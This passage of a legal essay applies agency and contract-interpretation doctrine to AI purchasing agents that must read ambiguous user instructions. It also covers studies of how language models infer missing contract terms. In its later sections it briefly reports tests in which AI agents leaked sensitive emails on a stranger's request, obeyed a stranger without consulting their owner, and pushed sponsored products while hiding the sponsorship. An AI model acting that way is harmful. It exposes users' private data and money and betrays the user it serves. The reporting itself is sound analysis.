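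Chief Justice Bertram of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, extended the rule in *Majeed v. Weiss* (1921). Samuel Weiss, a London merchant, worked in the region through a 24-year-old named Gordon Bonas. In April 1916 Weiss cabled Bonas about some coconut oil that Majeed, a Colombo trader whose firm was called "Alim", might sell: "You cable Alim renew." Weiss wanted a fresh offer so that he could look for a buyer in London. Bonas thought he should accept the offer if it came, and bought 150 tons. Weiss refused to confirm the purchase because nobody in London was buying.

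Bertram conceded that the cable contained no direction to buy and was not strictly ambiguous. But cables are short and leave gaps for the reader to fill, and he thought Bonas could reasonably read in an instruction to accept. On this view, the rule protects a human agent who fills in missing information as well as one who chooses between two readings. It also protects the seller, who can hold the principal to the contract. But Bertram had two other grounds for the same result. Weiss had presented Bonas to Majeed as his representative, and Weiss later took delivery of 48 tons of the oil and accounted for it at the contract price. Majeed would probably have won on those grounds alone, so the case is fairly weak support for extending the rule to missing information.

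### When the human agent can see the problem

Once agents had telegrams and telephones, they could less easily claim that there was no time to ask what an order meant. In *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a Court of Appeal case, two banks fought over a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. Lord Justice Robert Goff accepted the rule in *Ireland v Livingston* but added that anyone who relies on his own reading must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. He thought that if an ambiguity is obvious from the document itself, it may well be right for the recipient to have it cleared up before acting, if time permits, particularly with modern communications.

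Goff's wording was tentative, and it makes the duty to ask about a patent ambiguity depend on how obvious the doubt is, how easily the agent can reach the principal and how long the task can wait, rather than applying in every case. Kolt, relying on DeMott and the English treatise *Bowstead and Reynolds on Agency*, likewise writes that a human agent must seek clarification in some circumstances. He adds that asking burdens the principal and can defeat the point of delegating.

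Section 2.01 sets much the same limit for a different reason. Someone who finds two readings equally likely does not believe that the principal wants either one in particular. If he picks one anyway, he is gambling with her money, because he lacks the belief that would give him authority. So an agent that rates model A and model B as equally likely cannot rely on *Ireland v Livingston*. An agent that rates them 90 to 10 can fairly be said to believe that the principal wants the likelier one. Neither the English cases nor the Restatement sets a numerical threshold between those two points.

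Bonas would have had more trouble under Goff's approach. He was unsure what the cable meant, and he asked Majeed, who had just bought the oil and wanted to sell it. Weiss could have told him what it meant. Bonas received the cable on May 1, and by May 2 Weiss was cabling his refusal to confirm the purchase. An AI agent would make the same mistake if it asked the seller's chatbot which chairs the user probably meant.

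Doubt about what an instruction means is different from doubt about whether it is wise. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), a fraudster had tricked a customer into ordering payments from her own account. The UK Supreme Court held that, without an express term in the contract, her bank had no duty to hold back a payment it believed she had been tricked into authorizing. Banks have a narrower job than assistants, though. Under section 8.11 of the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, a human agent must reasonably try to pass on facts that the agent knows the principal would want. An AI agent with a clear order for model B at $420 may place it, but if it has noticed that the equally good model C costs $170, it should probably mention this first.

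### Smith v. Union Savings and Loan

In *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (1935), the Supreme Court of Colorado applied these ideas to a messy exchange of letters. Union, a lender in Wyoming, used B. T. Smith's company in Colorado to find borrowers. In March 1931 a Mrs. Ball applied through Smith for a $3,000 loan on her property. The application disclosed $525.61 in unpaid taxes and two balances that the city let owners pay in installments, $345.84 for street paving and $90.86 for a storm sewer. Smith was to use part of the loan to pay off debts that would rank ahead of Union's mortgage.

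Union approved the loan on condition that Mrs. Ball pay about $500 on "City improvement taxes" and the last part of her 1930 general tax. This did not match the figures in her application. Smith replied in April that, as he understood it, he would take care of all the unpaid taxes, including those for 1930, and all special assessments "that fall due during the year 1931". He had already written much the same thing to Union's man in Denver, and nobody at Union corrected him.

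A defect in the title then delayed the loan for about six months. On September 17 Smith wrote that he would "pay all taxes to date". Five days later Union sent the money, including a check for $551.60. Union wrote in its covering letter that the check should cover the improvement taxes in full and $114.90 in delinquent taxes. A bidder had paid that $114.90 for a claim on the property when the 1927 taxes went unpaid. But Colorado law required anyone who redeemed the property from such a sale to also pay penalties, costs and all the later taxes, which came to far more.

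| Debt | Amount Union knew of | What Smith paid |
|---|---|---|
| Paving | $345.84 (whole balance) | $121.73 (one installment) |
| Storm sewer | $90.86 (whole balance) | $14.51 (one installment) |
| Tax sale | $114.90 (bid price only) | $421.72 (with later taxes) |
| Total | $551.60 | $557.96 |

Mrs. Ball's loan went into default within a year. Union foreclosed, bought the property itself for $2,500 and was left with more than $1,000 that the borrowers could not pay. It then sued Smith and his company for $427.62 for failing to follow its instructions. The trial judge directed the jury to find for Union.

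The Supreme Court reversed and ordered judgment for Smith, leaving Union with the loss. Justice Bouck started with the first *Restatement of Agency*, which protects a human agent who follows "a reasonable but erroneous interpretation" of ambiguous orders. He found the letters ambiguous because they contradicted the application and each other. Smith's reading was reasonable because lenders in Colorado did not usually insist on paying installments before they fell due. Smith had also stated that reading plainly, and Union had not corrected it.

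The table suggests that Union expected $551.60 to cover everything, since the two balances and the bid price add up to exactly that amount. Bouck thought it would be "a violent presumption" to suppose so, but the opinion does not mention the match. Union almost certainly meant Smith to pay off the assessments in full, but it mistakenly thought that $114.90 would settle the tax sale. At the true cost of redemption, its plan would have required $858.42.

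The court may still have reached the right result, because Union had not sent Smith enough money to pay everything it wanted paid, and he had told Union in April which debts he planned to pay. But the September letter, with its words about paying "in full", came five days after his last statement, which was about how long the post then took between them, and it reads rather like a correction. A stricter court might have asked why Smith didn't write back to point out the shortfall.

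Union's silence helped Smith because Union had received his letters and was answering them. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia also treated silence as evidence. A New York paper company required its Sydney representatives to submit all contracts "for approval". The court applied *Ireland v Livingston* and held that this could reasonably mean that the representatives could make provisional contracts, which stood unless the company objected. If the company then failed to object within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that it had agreed. A user's instruction to her agent to "run purchases by me" is ambiguous in the same way. She may want to approve each order in advance, or only to hear about it while she can still cancel.

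An agent could use Smith's method by writing, "I'll order 20 of model A at $180, for delivery to the new office." If the user reads the message and lets the order go ahead, her silence is decent evidence that the agent understood her. Her silence is very weak evidence if the message went to an activity log that she never opens, or if the agent bought the chairs two seconds later. The message also has to commit the agent to one reading, which "I'll reorder the chairs as before" would not do because it repeats the ambiguity.

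### Whether agency law fits software

The case for applying agency law to AI agents starts from the fact that nobody can write complete instructions. Kolt borrows the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The user doesn't say which site to use, what to sell, whom to sell to or which sales methods are off limits. Computer scientists treat this as part of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people want when they state it incompletely or wrongly. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that if people leave out something they care about, the system will often push it to an extreme.

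Agency law has rules for human agents who work from incomplete orders. Riedl and Desai compare implied authority, which covers what a human agent reasonably understands the task to require, with the value alignment that developers try to train into models. They also find that value alignment lacks a duty of loyalty to the user. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and none of these quite amounts to taking one user's side against a platform or a seller.

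Agency law describes the behavior that developers want from an AI agent, but gives them little help in producing it. The law can assume that a human agent already has common sense, and it provides penalties for failing to use it. Kolt partly concedes this weakness in the parallel, writing that turning the duty of loyalty into something an AI agent can follow is, on some level, the alignment problem itself.

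In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue against applying agency law to AI agents. Agency law presumes one principal and one human agent. But an AI agent's behavior depends on whoever trained the model, whoever hosts it, the product's developer and the user, and the user can't see or change most of what the others did. The AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. There is also no profession of AI agents whose normal practice could set the standard of care. An earlier draft, *Agents Aren't Agents*, adds that software is not a legal person and so can't form agreements or hold property.

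The draft also considers treating the software as a subagent, someone a human agent appoints to do part of the work. Its example is an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agents pitch a new author's book to publishers. A subagent must be personally liable to the author and must put her interests ahead of LitAI's. The software meets neither requirement, because it can't pay and LitAI's instructions can override the author's. The draft concludes that the only plausible human agent here is LitAI, which would be responsible for everything its software does.

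Divided control seems to me the less serious of these objections, at least when the user knows about it. A lawyer follows rules that his client didn't write, and he won't lie to a court for her. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a principal can consent to a conflict of interest if the human agent deals fairly with her and discloses the material facts. So a provider's published safety rules are compatible with loyal service, but hidden commercial instructions are not. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models in which most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

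### A standard for reading and a rule about money

Agency law sets a standard for judging how someone read an order, and it decides who pays if the reading was wrong. The objections mostly concern who pays. Whether an agent has legal personality, assets or a fear of lawsuits matters if somebody wants to collect damages from it, but it doesn't affect whether a reasonable person with the agent's information would have ordered model A.

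Section 3.05 of the Restatement partly separates the power to act for a principal from liability. Nearly anyone can have that power, but a person's own legal capacity determines what duties and liabilities he takes on. A parent can send a child to the shop and owe the shopkeeper for what the child buys, even if nobody could sue the child for bringing home the wrong bread. The section covers only persons, so it does not make software a legal agent, but it shows that someone can act for another without being able to pay for mistakes.

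*Ireland v Livingston* transfers badly to AI agents as a rule about who pays. It gives a human agent a defense: the principal bears the loss if the agent read the order reasonably, though the agent may have to bear it if the reading was unreasonable. An AI agent doesn't need this defense because it wouldn't have to pay, but its provider could use it to argue that the software read the order reasonably and the user should therefore bear the $540 restocking fee. That argument has some force, but a provider that makes it should also accept the other half of the rule and pay when the reading was unreasonable.

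Even without any of this, a developer can use the standard for reading in section 2.02 to test an agent before anyone loses money. The developer can check whether the agent used a meaning that the user had already explained to it and, if not, whether it read her words as a reasonable person would with the same files open. The developer can also check whether anyone else's interests influenced the agent's choice.

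### What counts as reasonable for an AI agent

Section 2.02 refers to a reasonable person "in the agent's position". An AI agent's position includes files it can easily search and a capacity for arithmetic that no clerk has. So an AI agent should sometimes have to find a meaning that a human agent could be excused for missing. Smith may never have added the two balances to the bid price. An AI agent with the same letters could easily have done so and seen what Union intended. It should not then have followed a different reading without telling Union about the shortfall. *Agents Aren't Agents* points to another reason for a higher standard. The duty of care takes into account any special skill that a human agent claims to have, and providers advertise their products as highly capable.

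Holding an agent to a higher standard for finding information should not permit it to act on inferences that nobody can follow. Suppose an agent detects a pattern in ten years of invoices and concludes that the user wants model B in green. If no reasonable person would draw that conclusion even after seeing the invoices, the agent has no authority under section 2.02 to act on it, however good its statistics are. It can suggest green chairs to the user and let her decide.

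Agents also make mistakes that people would not. Cheong and colleagues describe tests in which agents handed over 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records because someone other than the owner had called the request urgent. In another case, an agent recognized that it should consult its owner before obeying a stranger, but obeyed without doing so. An AI agent should have to read an instruction at least as well as a competent human assistant, and better where it has better tools. If the standard were instead what is reasonable for a language model, an error would become more reasonable the more often models made it. English negligence law similarly holds learner drivers to the standard of a competent driver.

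Repeated runs help to expose lucky guesses, and they also give evidence of what an agent believed. Courts had no such evidence about Smith or Bonas, because no judge could have Bonas read the cable afresh, but a developer can give an agent the same instruction and files a hundred times. If the agent orders model A in 97 runs, it probably had a fairly stable reading of "same as last time". If it orders model A in 55 runs and model B in 45, each order may look reasonable by itself, but it would be hard to argue that the agent believed the user wanted either one.

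## Resolving ambiguity from context, past dealings and purpose

An agent that orders model A in 97 runs out of 100 interprets the instruction consistently, but it could be wrong all 97 times. To judge its interpretation, we have to look at the evidence for it, as courts have long done with contracts. In *Contract Interpretation and the Parol Evidence Rule*, Silverstein (2020) describes disputes over interpretation as the largest source of contract litigation.

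### The American order of evidence

When American courts interpret a contract, they give most weight to its express terms, then to course of performance, then to course of dealing, and least to usage of trade. This ranking appears in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have enacted, and in section 203 of the contracts Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Contract Law* reprints.

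A course of performance is the way the parties have behaved under the agreement in dispute. Section 1-303 of the Code requires repeated occasions for performance, and the other party must have known what was happening, had a chance to object, and accepted it or let it pass (New York State Senate, *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*, 2014). A course of dealing comes from the parties' earlier transactions and counts if it fairly establishes "a common basis of understanding" (Maine Legislature, *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing and Usage of Trade*). A usage of trade is a practice so regular in a place or line of business that people can expect others to follow it. A party relying on a usage must prove that it exists.

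The ranking puts evidence about this particular deal first and evidence about deals in general last. People can depart from the custom of their trade or from their own habits, and the evidence closest to the deal is most likely to show that they have.

Under section 202, courts should give the parties' main purpose "great weight" if they can work out what it was, although purpose isn't part of the ranking. Purpose can even modify explicit language. In one of the Restatement's examples, a divorced father agrees to pay $1,200 a year for his son until the boy enters college, and $2,200 a year while he studies. The son leaves school at 19 and goes into the army. Read literally, the agreement still requires the father to pay $1,200 a year, because his son hasn't entered college. But if the main purpose was to pay for the son's maintenance and education, the father owes nothing during the military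 service.

The parties must share the purpose for it to settle an ambiguity. In *White City Shopping Center v. PR Restaurants* (2006), a Massachusetts case in Open Casebook's *Interpretation Basics*, a Panera café's lease barred its landlord from renting to other restaurants that sold many sandwiches. The landlord then rented to Qdoba, which sells burritos and tacos. Panera argued that these were sandwiches, but the judge refused to block the new restaurant. Panera clearly wanted to keep competitors out, but a landlord usually wants to fill its shops, so an appeal to purpose would not have helped Panera much.

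Courts also prefer a reading that makes the terms reasonable. Open Casebook gives the example of a patent license with a royalty of 50 cents per 1,000 feet of pipe for a yearly output of up to 5,000,000 feet, and 30 cents for an output above that. Under a literal reading, a maker of 4,000,000 feet would owe $2,000 and a maker of 6,000,000 feet only $1,800. A court would apply the lower rate only to the output above 5,000,000 feet, so the second maker would owe $2,800.

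Specific terms outweigh general ones, and terms the parties added for a particular contract outweigh standard ones. The rules in section 203 only help to choose between reasonable readings, and they don't override evidence of what the parties actually meant.

### Frigaliment v. B.N.S.

In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960), a judge used nearly all of this evidence to interpret one word. In 1957 Frigaliment, a Swiss company, agreed to buy frozen chicken in two sizes from B.N.S., a New York exporter. The larger birds, of 2½ to 3 pounds, turned out to be stewing chickens. Frigaliment had wanted young birds for broiling and frying, so it sued. Judge Henry Friendly, who heard the case in a federal court under New York law, wrote, "The issue is, what is chicken?" Open Casebook reprints his opinion.

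Friendly started with the contract. Dictionaries supported both sides. Frigaliment pointed out that the smaller birds had to be young, because old ones don't come in that size, and argued that the larger birds therefore had to be young too. Friendly replied that a seller could fill an order for apples of two sizes with two different kinds of apple. The contract also said "Grade A, Government Inspected", and the Department of Agriculture's regulations listed six classes of chicken, including "Hen or stewing chicken or fowl". B.N.S. argued that the contract had adopted the regulations' definitions, and Friendly saw some force in this.

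He then turned to the negotiations. The parties had cabled each other mostly in German but had used the English word "chicken". Frigaliment said it chose the English word because the German "Huhn" covers stewing birds and it thought "chicken" did not. But a B.N.S. officer testified that when he asked Frigaliment's go-between what kind of chickens it wanted, the go-between answered "any kind of chickens" and confirmed that the cable meant "Huhn".

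Frigaliment also claimed that "chicken" meant a young bird in the poultry trade. B.N.S. had only just entered that trade, so Frigaliment had to prove either that B.N.S. knew of the usage or that practically everyone did. Friendly gave less weight to its witnesses' testimony because of how they had handled their own orders. A buyer for Swiss cooperatives testified that he would understand "chicken" as a broiler, but he wrote "broiler" in his own contracts when he wanted one. An officer of a supplier said that the word excluded stewing birds, but when B.N.S. had asked him for chickens, he had asked whether it wanted "fowl or frying chickens". A witness for B.N.S. said that chicken was "everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey".

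The price also supported B.N.S.'s reading. Frigaliment had offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when young ones cost 35 to 37 cents, so B.N.S. would have lost between $1,500 and $3,000 by supplying young birds for the 75,000 pounds in the first contract. It paid 30 cents a pound for stewing chickens, which left $2,250 before other costs. Friendly thought Frigaliment must have expected B.N.S. to make some profit.

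B.N.S. finally argued that Frigaliment had let the second shipment go ahead after learning what was in the first. Friendly gave this no weight in deciding what the contract meant, because Frigaliment had protested at once and kept insisting on young birds. The result would be the same under the modern definition of course of performance, since a party who objects has not acquiesced.

B.N.S. had believed that stewing chickens would satisfy the contract, and its belief matched one of the word's objective meanings. Frigaliment may just as sincerely have meant young birds, but Friendly didn't have to decide that. As the plaintiff, Frigaliment had to prove that the contract used "chicken" in the narrower sense, and it had not done so. If B.N.S. had instead sued for the price of birds that Frigaliment had refused, the same evidence might not have been enough to prove its case.

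### The same evidence for the chairs

The chair order can go through the same steps. Each kind of evidence could favor either model, depending on the facts.

| Evidence | Facts that favor model A | Facts that favor model B |
|---|---|---|
| Express words | She writes "same as last time" after reading her colleague's order | She adds "the $420 ones" |
| Course of performance | Under a standing order, she has approved three deliveries of model A | She complained about the first delivery of model A |
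| Course of dealing | The agent has always taken "same as last time" to mean the firm's latest order, and she was content | The agent has always taken it to mean her own latest order, and she was content |
| Usage of trade | Office buyers use the phrase for the latest order | Suppliers call only desk chairs "office chairs", and model A is a stacking chair |
| Purpose | The chairs are for a meeting room | The chairs are for new staff who will sit at desks all day |

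With only the instruction and the two past orders, the agent has less evidence than the table might suggest. The wording favors model A, because "last time" normally means the most recent time. "Reorder" points slightly the other way, since people usually reorder things they ordered themselves. A single order has no course of performance, and two past orders for different chairs don't make a course of dealing. The only other evidence is what most people mean by the phrase, which also favors model A.

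The user's silence about past purchases, like her silence about a planned one, is good evidence only if she noticed the purchases. If the invoices for a standing order of model A went to the accounts department, the agent has only its own earlier guesses to rely on, and it shouldn't treat them as her instructions.

The preference for terms added for the occasion helps when a request conflicts with a stored setting. If the agent's memory contains the line "prefer the cheaper product" and today's message asks for "the same $420 chairs as last time", the agent should follow today's message. But a deployer's list of approved shops limits what the agent may do regardless of what the user meant, so it isn't evidence of her meaning and today's message can't override it.

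The burden of proof has no real equivalent for an AI agent. Friendly could dismiss a claim when the evidence didn't settle the question, but an agent that doesn't act on the instruction leaves the user without chairs. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the agent has to choose a default or ask her.

### Words and gaps

Interpretation gives meaning to the parties' words, while gap filling supplies a term where they used none. Under section 204 of the Restatement, when the parties have left out an essential term, a court supplies one that is "reasonable in the circumstances". *Generative Gap Filling* explains that courts first consider what term the parties would probably have used, and turn to community standards of fairness only if they find no agreement. The boundary between interpretation and gap filling is blurry, and Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, observed that people can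 always describe an ambiguity as a gap.

English courts use a test for implied terms from *Shirlaw v. Southern Foundries* (1939). They imagine a bystander suggesting the missing term during negotiations. If both parties would have answered "Oh, of course!", the term is part of the contract.

An agent could use this test when the seller has discontinued the product that the user wants. The agent would imagine a bystander asking the user, "And if they no longer make it, the nearest equivalent?" For printer paper, she would say "of course". For 20 chairs that have to match the 40 already in the room, she might say "certainly not", so the agent shouldn't buy a substitute. For chairs that stand alone, her answer is hard to predict, so the test doesn't fill the gap.

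The reason an instruction leaves something out also matters. Contracts scholars distinguish parties who disagreed and left the point open, parties who thought it not worth writing down, and parties who never considered it. A user who doesn't mention delivery probably thinks it too obvious to mention. She may never have imagined that the chair would go out of production. If she names no maximum price because her firm is still arguing about the budget, she has no limit for the agent to infer, and an agent that chose one would be settling the argument for the firm.

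An open-ended instruction still has limits. According to a Restatement comment in Open Casebook, someone who hands over a check with the amount blank does not authorize "an infinite figure". Likewise, a user who names no maximum price hasn't agreed to pay an unlimited price.

### Predicting a hidden term

*Generative Gap Filling* tested how well readers could infer a missing term from the rest of a contract. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman took three real contracts from court files, hid a clause in each, and invented a dispute that the clause would settle. In the first, a booking agency wanted its commission on a concert that a rapper had canceled after a fall. In the second, lawyers wanted their fee after an injured worker accepted a $60,000 settlement without consulting them. In the third, a tea company told its supplier to expect an order for 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take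 them. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The six language models were right 88% of the time, the 48 lawyers and judges 59%, and the 465 lay readers 55%. The difference between the lawyers and the lay readers was not statistically significant, and the lawyers did worse than the lay readers on the dispute about the bottles. Most of the lawyers who got that dispute wrong assumed that the tea company owed money only for signed purchase orders. These parties had agreed on something else, though paying only for signed orders is sensible and probably the usual arrangement.

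The models made a similar mistake when a follow-up question asked what price the supplier could charge for the bottles. In the 84 runs where a model had answered the first question correctly, it never answered the second correctly. In 81 of them it chose the price printed near the start of the contract, although the hidden clause let the supplier charge the current price or the cost of materials plus storage.

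Arbel and Hoffman also tested whether the models were using the text of the contracts. When the models saw only a contract's title, accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. The whole drop came from the booking agency's contract, where the models did barely better than chance. They did just as well without the text for the lawyers' fee and the bottles. When the contracts were rewritten to favor the other side, accuracy fell to 60%, and Arbel and Hoffman call the models "excessively obstinate".

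Three contracts are a small sample, so the researchers repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts, nearly all filed with the US securities regulator in 2025 and 2026. The six models were right 87% of the time overall, with individual scores between 84% and 92%. Memorization can't explain this, at least for the two models with published training dates, because companies filed 112 of the contracts after those dates and those models did just as well on them.

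Accuracy varied widely around the average. It was 98% for promissory notes, which are highly standardized, but 76% for employment agreements and 61% for clauses about who compensates whom for losses. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or commercial default, but only 59.8% when it reversed the default. These two figures are approximate because another model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual.

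All six models also missed the same five contracts, each of which reversed a common default, and they all chose the same wrong answer on two of them. Asking a second model is therefore weak protection against this kind of mistake. Running one model a hundred times is also weak protection, because an agent that orders product model A every time may have understood what this user wants or only what the average customer wants.

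Suppose these rates applied to an agent handling 1,000 requests, of which 900 express ordinary wishes and 100 express unusual ones. The agent would get about 58 of the ordinary requests and 40 of the unusual ones wrong. It would be right about 90% of the time overall, but the unusual requests, a tenth of the total, would account for about two-fifths of its mistakes. Instructions are not contracts and the real rates will differ, but an agent could easily have a good average score and still serve people with unusual tastes badly.

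### What the critics say

Some critics doubt that any experiment can show that a model interprets legal texts correctly. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), quoted in *Generative Gap Filling*, that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Without an agreed right answer, nobody can measure how often a model is right. Jonathan Choi adds that models' legal judgments change with the wording of the question and the choice of model. Others warn that lawyers can steer a model toward the answer they want, and some deny that models have access to meaning at all.

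Arbel and Hoffman designed the hidden-term test to answer the first objection, since the right answer is whatever the parties wrote. This works for terms that the parties agreed on. But a real gap has no original clause to check an answer against, and a hidden clause may have left traces in the rest of the document. Arbel and Hoffman also concede that their test provides little evidence about cases where the parties disagreed or did not want a court to fill the gap. They guess, without having tested it, that in most live contract disputes the parties had agreed on a term without writing it down, or would have agreed if they had thought about it.

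Arbel and Hoffman's answer to Choi is only partly reassuring. By their recalculation of his figures, rewording the question changed one model's verdict in at most 3% of cases in two of his five scenarios, but in between 28% and 52% of cases in two others. They excuse this because Choi picked hard appellate disputes. But an agent also meets hard cases, where its user most needs it to be consistent.

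The right answer is usually easier to establish for an instruction than for a contract, because the user often knows what she wanted. A developer could ask people to describe a purchase in full and then write the one-line instruction they would really send. Giving the agent the line but not the description would test whether it can work out what the user privately meant. To learn whether a reasonable reader could have done so, the developer would also need to give human assistants the same line and the same files.

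### Twelve ways to read a rule

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that courts' methods of interpretation could help models deal with ambiguous rules. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, including one to "minimize assumptions about the user not explicitly supported by the dialogue". They then asked five language models to judge whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules in more than 85%.

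The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of judges who give each answer. For five judges answering a yes-or-no question, with logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 when they all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two.

The researchers then gave the judges twelve strategies for interpreting the rules. One was to read narrowly, by the text, and another was to read broadly, by the purpose. The other ten came from canons, the rules of thumb that courts apply to statutes. The researchers tested all twelve on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had divided the judges most. For each of these rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy, so having one usually helped, though how much depended on the rule. Many strategies reduced disagreement about assumptions, but only a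 few did so for a rule that replies should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Without a strategy, all five models leaned toward broad readings.

Agents can agree on the wrong reading. Five agents told to read literally might all send the chairs to the firm's old office. The study's second experiment has a similar problem. The researchers rewrote rules until one model gave nearly the same answer under all twelve strategies, which reduced average entropy from 0.265 to 0.027. One rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule that they must not "promote or condone" it. Most of the seven people who checked the rewritten rules saw no substantial change in meaning, but a reply that never mentions torture satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. He et al. acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still means what its author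 intended.

### The developers' guidance

OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's current constitution both reject purely literal reading. OpenAI assumes that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person. Rather like a usage of trade, that assumption applies until something about the particular user displaces it. Anthropic starts instead from what the particular user most plausibly wants. The difference is probably small in practice, since both companies tell their models to use context. Given only the chair order, an agent following either approach would probably choose model A.

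Anthropic also asks Claude to consider the user's wellbeing, which is a good reason to give advice but poor evidence of what the user meant. According to the Restatement's comments, people may make agreements that seem unreasonable to others. If the user clearly orders the $180 chair for someone with a bad back, the agent can recommend the better chair, but it shouldn't conclude that she meant to order that one.

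Neither company gives its models a ranking like the one in section 203. OpenAI ranks the people who give instructions, which settles whether a deployer's rule overrides a user's request, but not whether the user's latest instruction is better evidence of what she means than her usual one. Anthropic leaves the weighing to Claude's judgment. An agent could adopt the section 203 ranking fairly directly. It would look first at what the user wrote today, then at how she responded to earlier steps in the same task, then at what she meant by the same phrase in the past, and finally at what most people mean by it. At each step it would check the result against her purpose, if known. Language models are already very good at predicting what most people mean, so the main benefit would be that the agent checks the user's own history first.

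## Mutual misunderstanding and mutual mistake

Even after a careful search of the evidence, two readings can be equally good, or the one good reading can rest on a false belief. Contract law treats these as different problems. In a misunderstanding, the parties attach different meanings to the same words, as when the user means model B by "same as last time" and the agent takes it to mean model A. In a mutual mistake, they agree on the meaning but share a false belief about the facts. For example, both might take the order to mean model B and believe that the seller still makes it, when production ended last spring. Asking the user what she meant would clear up the misunderstanding but not the mistake, because she also believes that model B is still made.

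English lawyers often say "mutual mistake" for a misunderstanding and "common mistake" for a false belief that both parties share. The American terms are easier to distinguish.

### Two ships named Peerless

The standard example of a misunderstanding is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 case from the English Court of Exchequer. The buyers agreed to buy 125 bales of Indian cotton "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay". Two ships called Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller offered cotton from the December ship, and the buyers refused it because they had meant the October one.

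The seller's lawyer asked the court to rule that this defense would fail even if it was true. He argued that the ship's name mattered only if the ship sank, which would end the deal, so cotton from any Peerless would do. Chief Baron Pollock compared this to selling someone goods in warehouse A and then delivering similar goods from warehouse B. Mellish, for the buyers, argued that the ambiguity was latent, meaning that the contract looked clear until it emerged that two ships had the same name. He said the court could therefore hear evidence of what each side had meant, and that if they had meant different ships, they had never agreed. The judges stopped him there and decided for the buyers in one sentence, without giving reasons.

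So the rule lawyers take from the case is the winning side's argument. The judges heard no evidence about which ship the seller had in mind. Later readers have also made the rule more objective than Mellish did. According to the English case digest *Raffles v Wichelhaus and Another*, the agreement failed because its words could objectively refer to either ship. On that view, a private misunderstanding isn't enough. If everyone in the cotton trade had used "Peerless" for the December ship alone, the buyers would probably have had to take the cotton.

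### Who had reason to know

Section 20 of the contracts Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formation*, applies the test of section 201 to parties who attach "materially different meanings" to what they said. For the cotton, it works out as follows:

| Who had reason to know what the other side meant? | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither side | No contract |
| Both sides | No contract |
| Only the seller | A contract for the October cotton |
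| Only the buyers | A contract for the December cotton |

One party's actual knowledge of a misunderstanding counts for more than the other's carelessness. If a seller knew that the buyers meant the October ship and let them think he agreed, he could not defend himself by saying that they should have checked the shipping news.

An Idaho court applied the rule for two innocent parties in *Konic International Corporation v. Spokane Computer Services, Inc.* (1985). An employee of Spokane Computer asked the price of a surge protector, and Konic's salesman answered "fifty-six twenty". He meant $5,620, but the employee heard $56.20, a believable price because the other models he had looked at cost between $50 and $200. Konic shipped the device and Spokane installed it. Spokane's president later realized that the parts alone were worth more than $56 and had the device switched off. The court held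 that the two companies had never formed a contract. It could just as well have reached the same result by finding that both men had reason to know of the misunderstanding, since either could have cleared it up by saying "thousand" or "dollars and cents".

The rule that there is no contract when both sides were careless ignores the possibility that one was much more careless than the other. In *The Effect of Misunderstanding on Contract Formation and Reformation*, Palmer argued that the draft that became section 20 denied a contract in some situations where courts should and almost certainly would find one, and created contracts in others where there should be none. The rule has nevertheless survived. Under a New Mexico jury instruction published by NMOneSource (1991), there is no assent if neither party had reason to know the other's meaning, or if both did.

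Courts find no contract in these cases because any other answer would force someone into a deal he didn't mean to make. They often do force people into such deals, as *Lucy v. Zehmer* shows, but they can usually justify it by one side's fault or the other's reasonable reliance. When both sides are equally innocent or equally at fault, those reasons favor neither. Finding no contract also does little harm if nobody has performed, since the seller still has his cotton and the buyers still have their money. After delivery, the goods or money that changed hands must be returned. The Uniform Commercial Code has a rule of this kind for parties who intended to be bound only once they had settled a price, and never settled one. The buyer must return the goods or, if he can't, pay their reasonable value, and the seller must return any money he has received.

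### Instructions with no correct reading

An instruction can fail in the same way if we judge it by how a reasonable reader would understand it. If the evidence is evenly balanced between chair models A and B, an agent can correctly understand that the user wants 20 more of one of them, but it has no correct reading to act on. If we judge the instruction by what the user privately meant, a correct reading exists because the user had a particular chair in mind, but the agent can't find it.

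When the user is a firm, even that test can fail. Suppose two managers approve the chair order together, and one means model A while the other means model B. The firm's records can't show which model "the user" meant, because the firm never chose between them. The agent has to ask both managers. If it asks only the one who replies first, it will get a clear answer that the other never agreed to.

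Agency law differs once a human agent has acted, because *Ireland v Livingston* protects his reasonable reading. One reason is that the principal wrote the order alone, whereas a buyer and a seller both adopt the words of their contract. The agent is also acting for the principal's benefit, not bargaining against her. The loss also already exists, so if a court declared the order meaningless after a broker had bought 20 chairs, he would be left with chairs he bought only because someone else asked him to.

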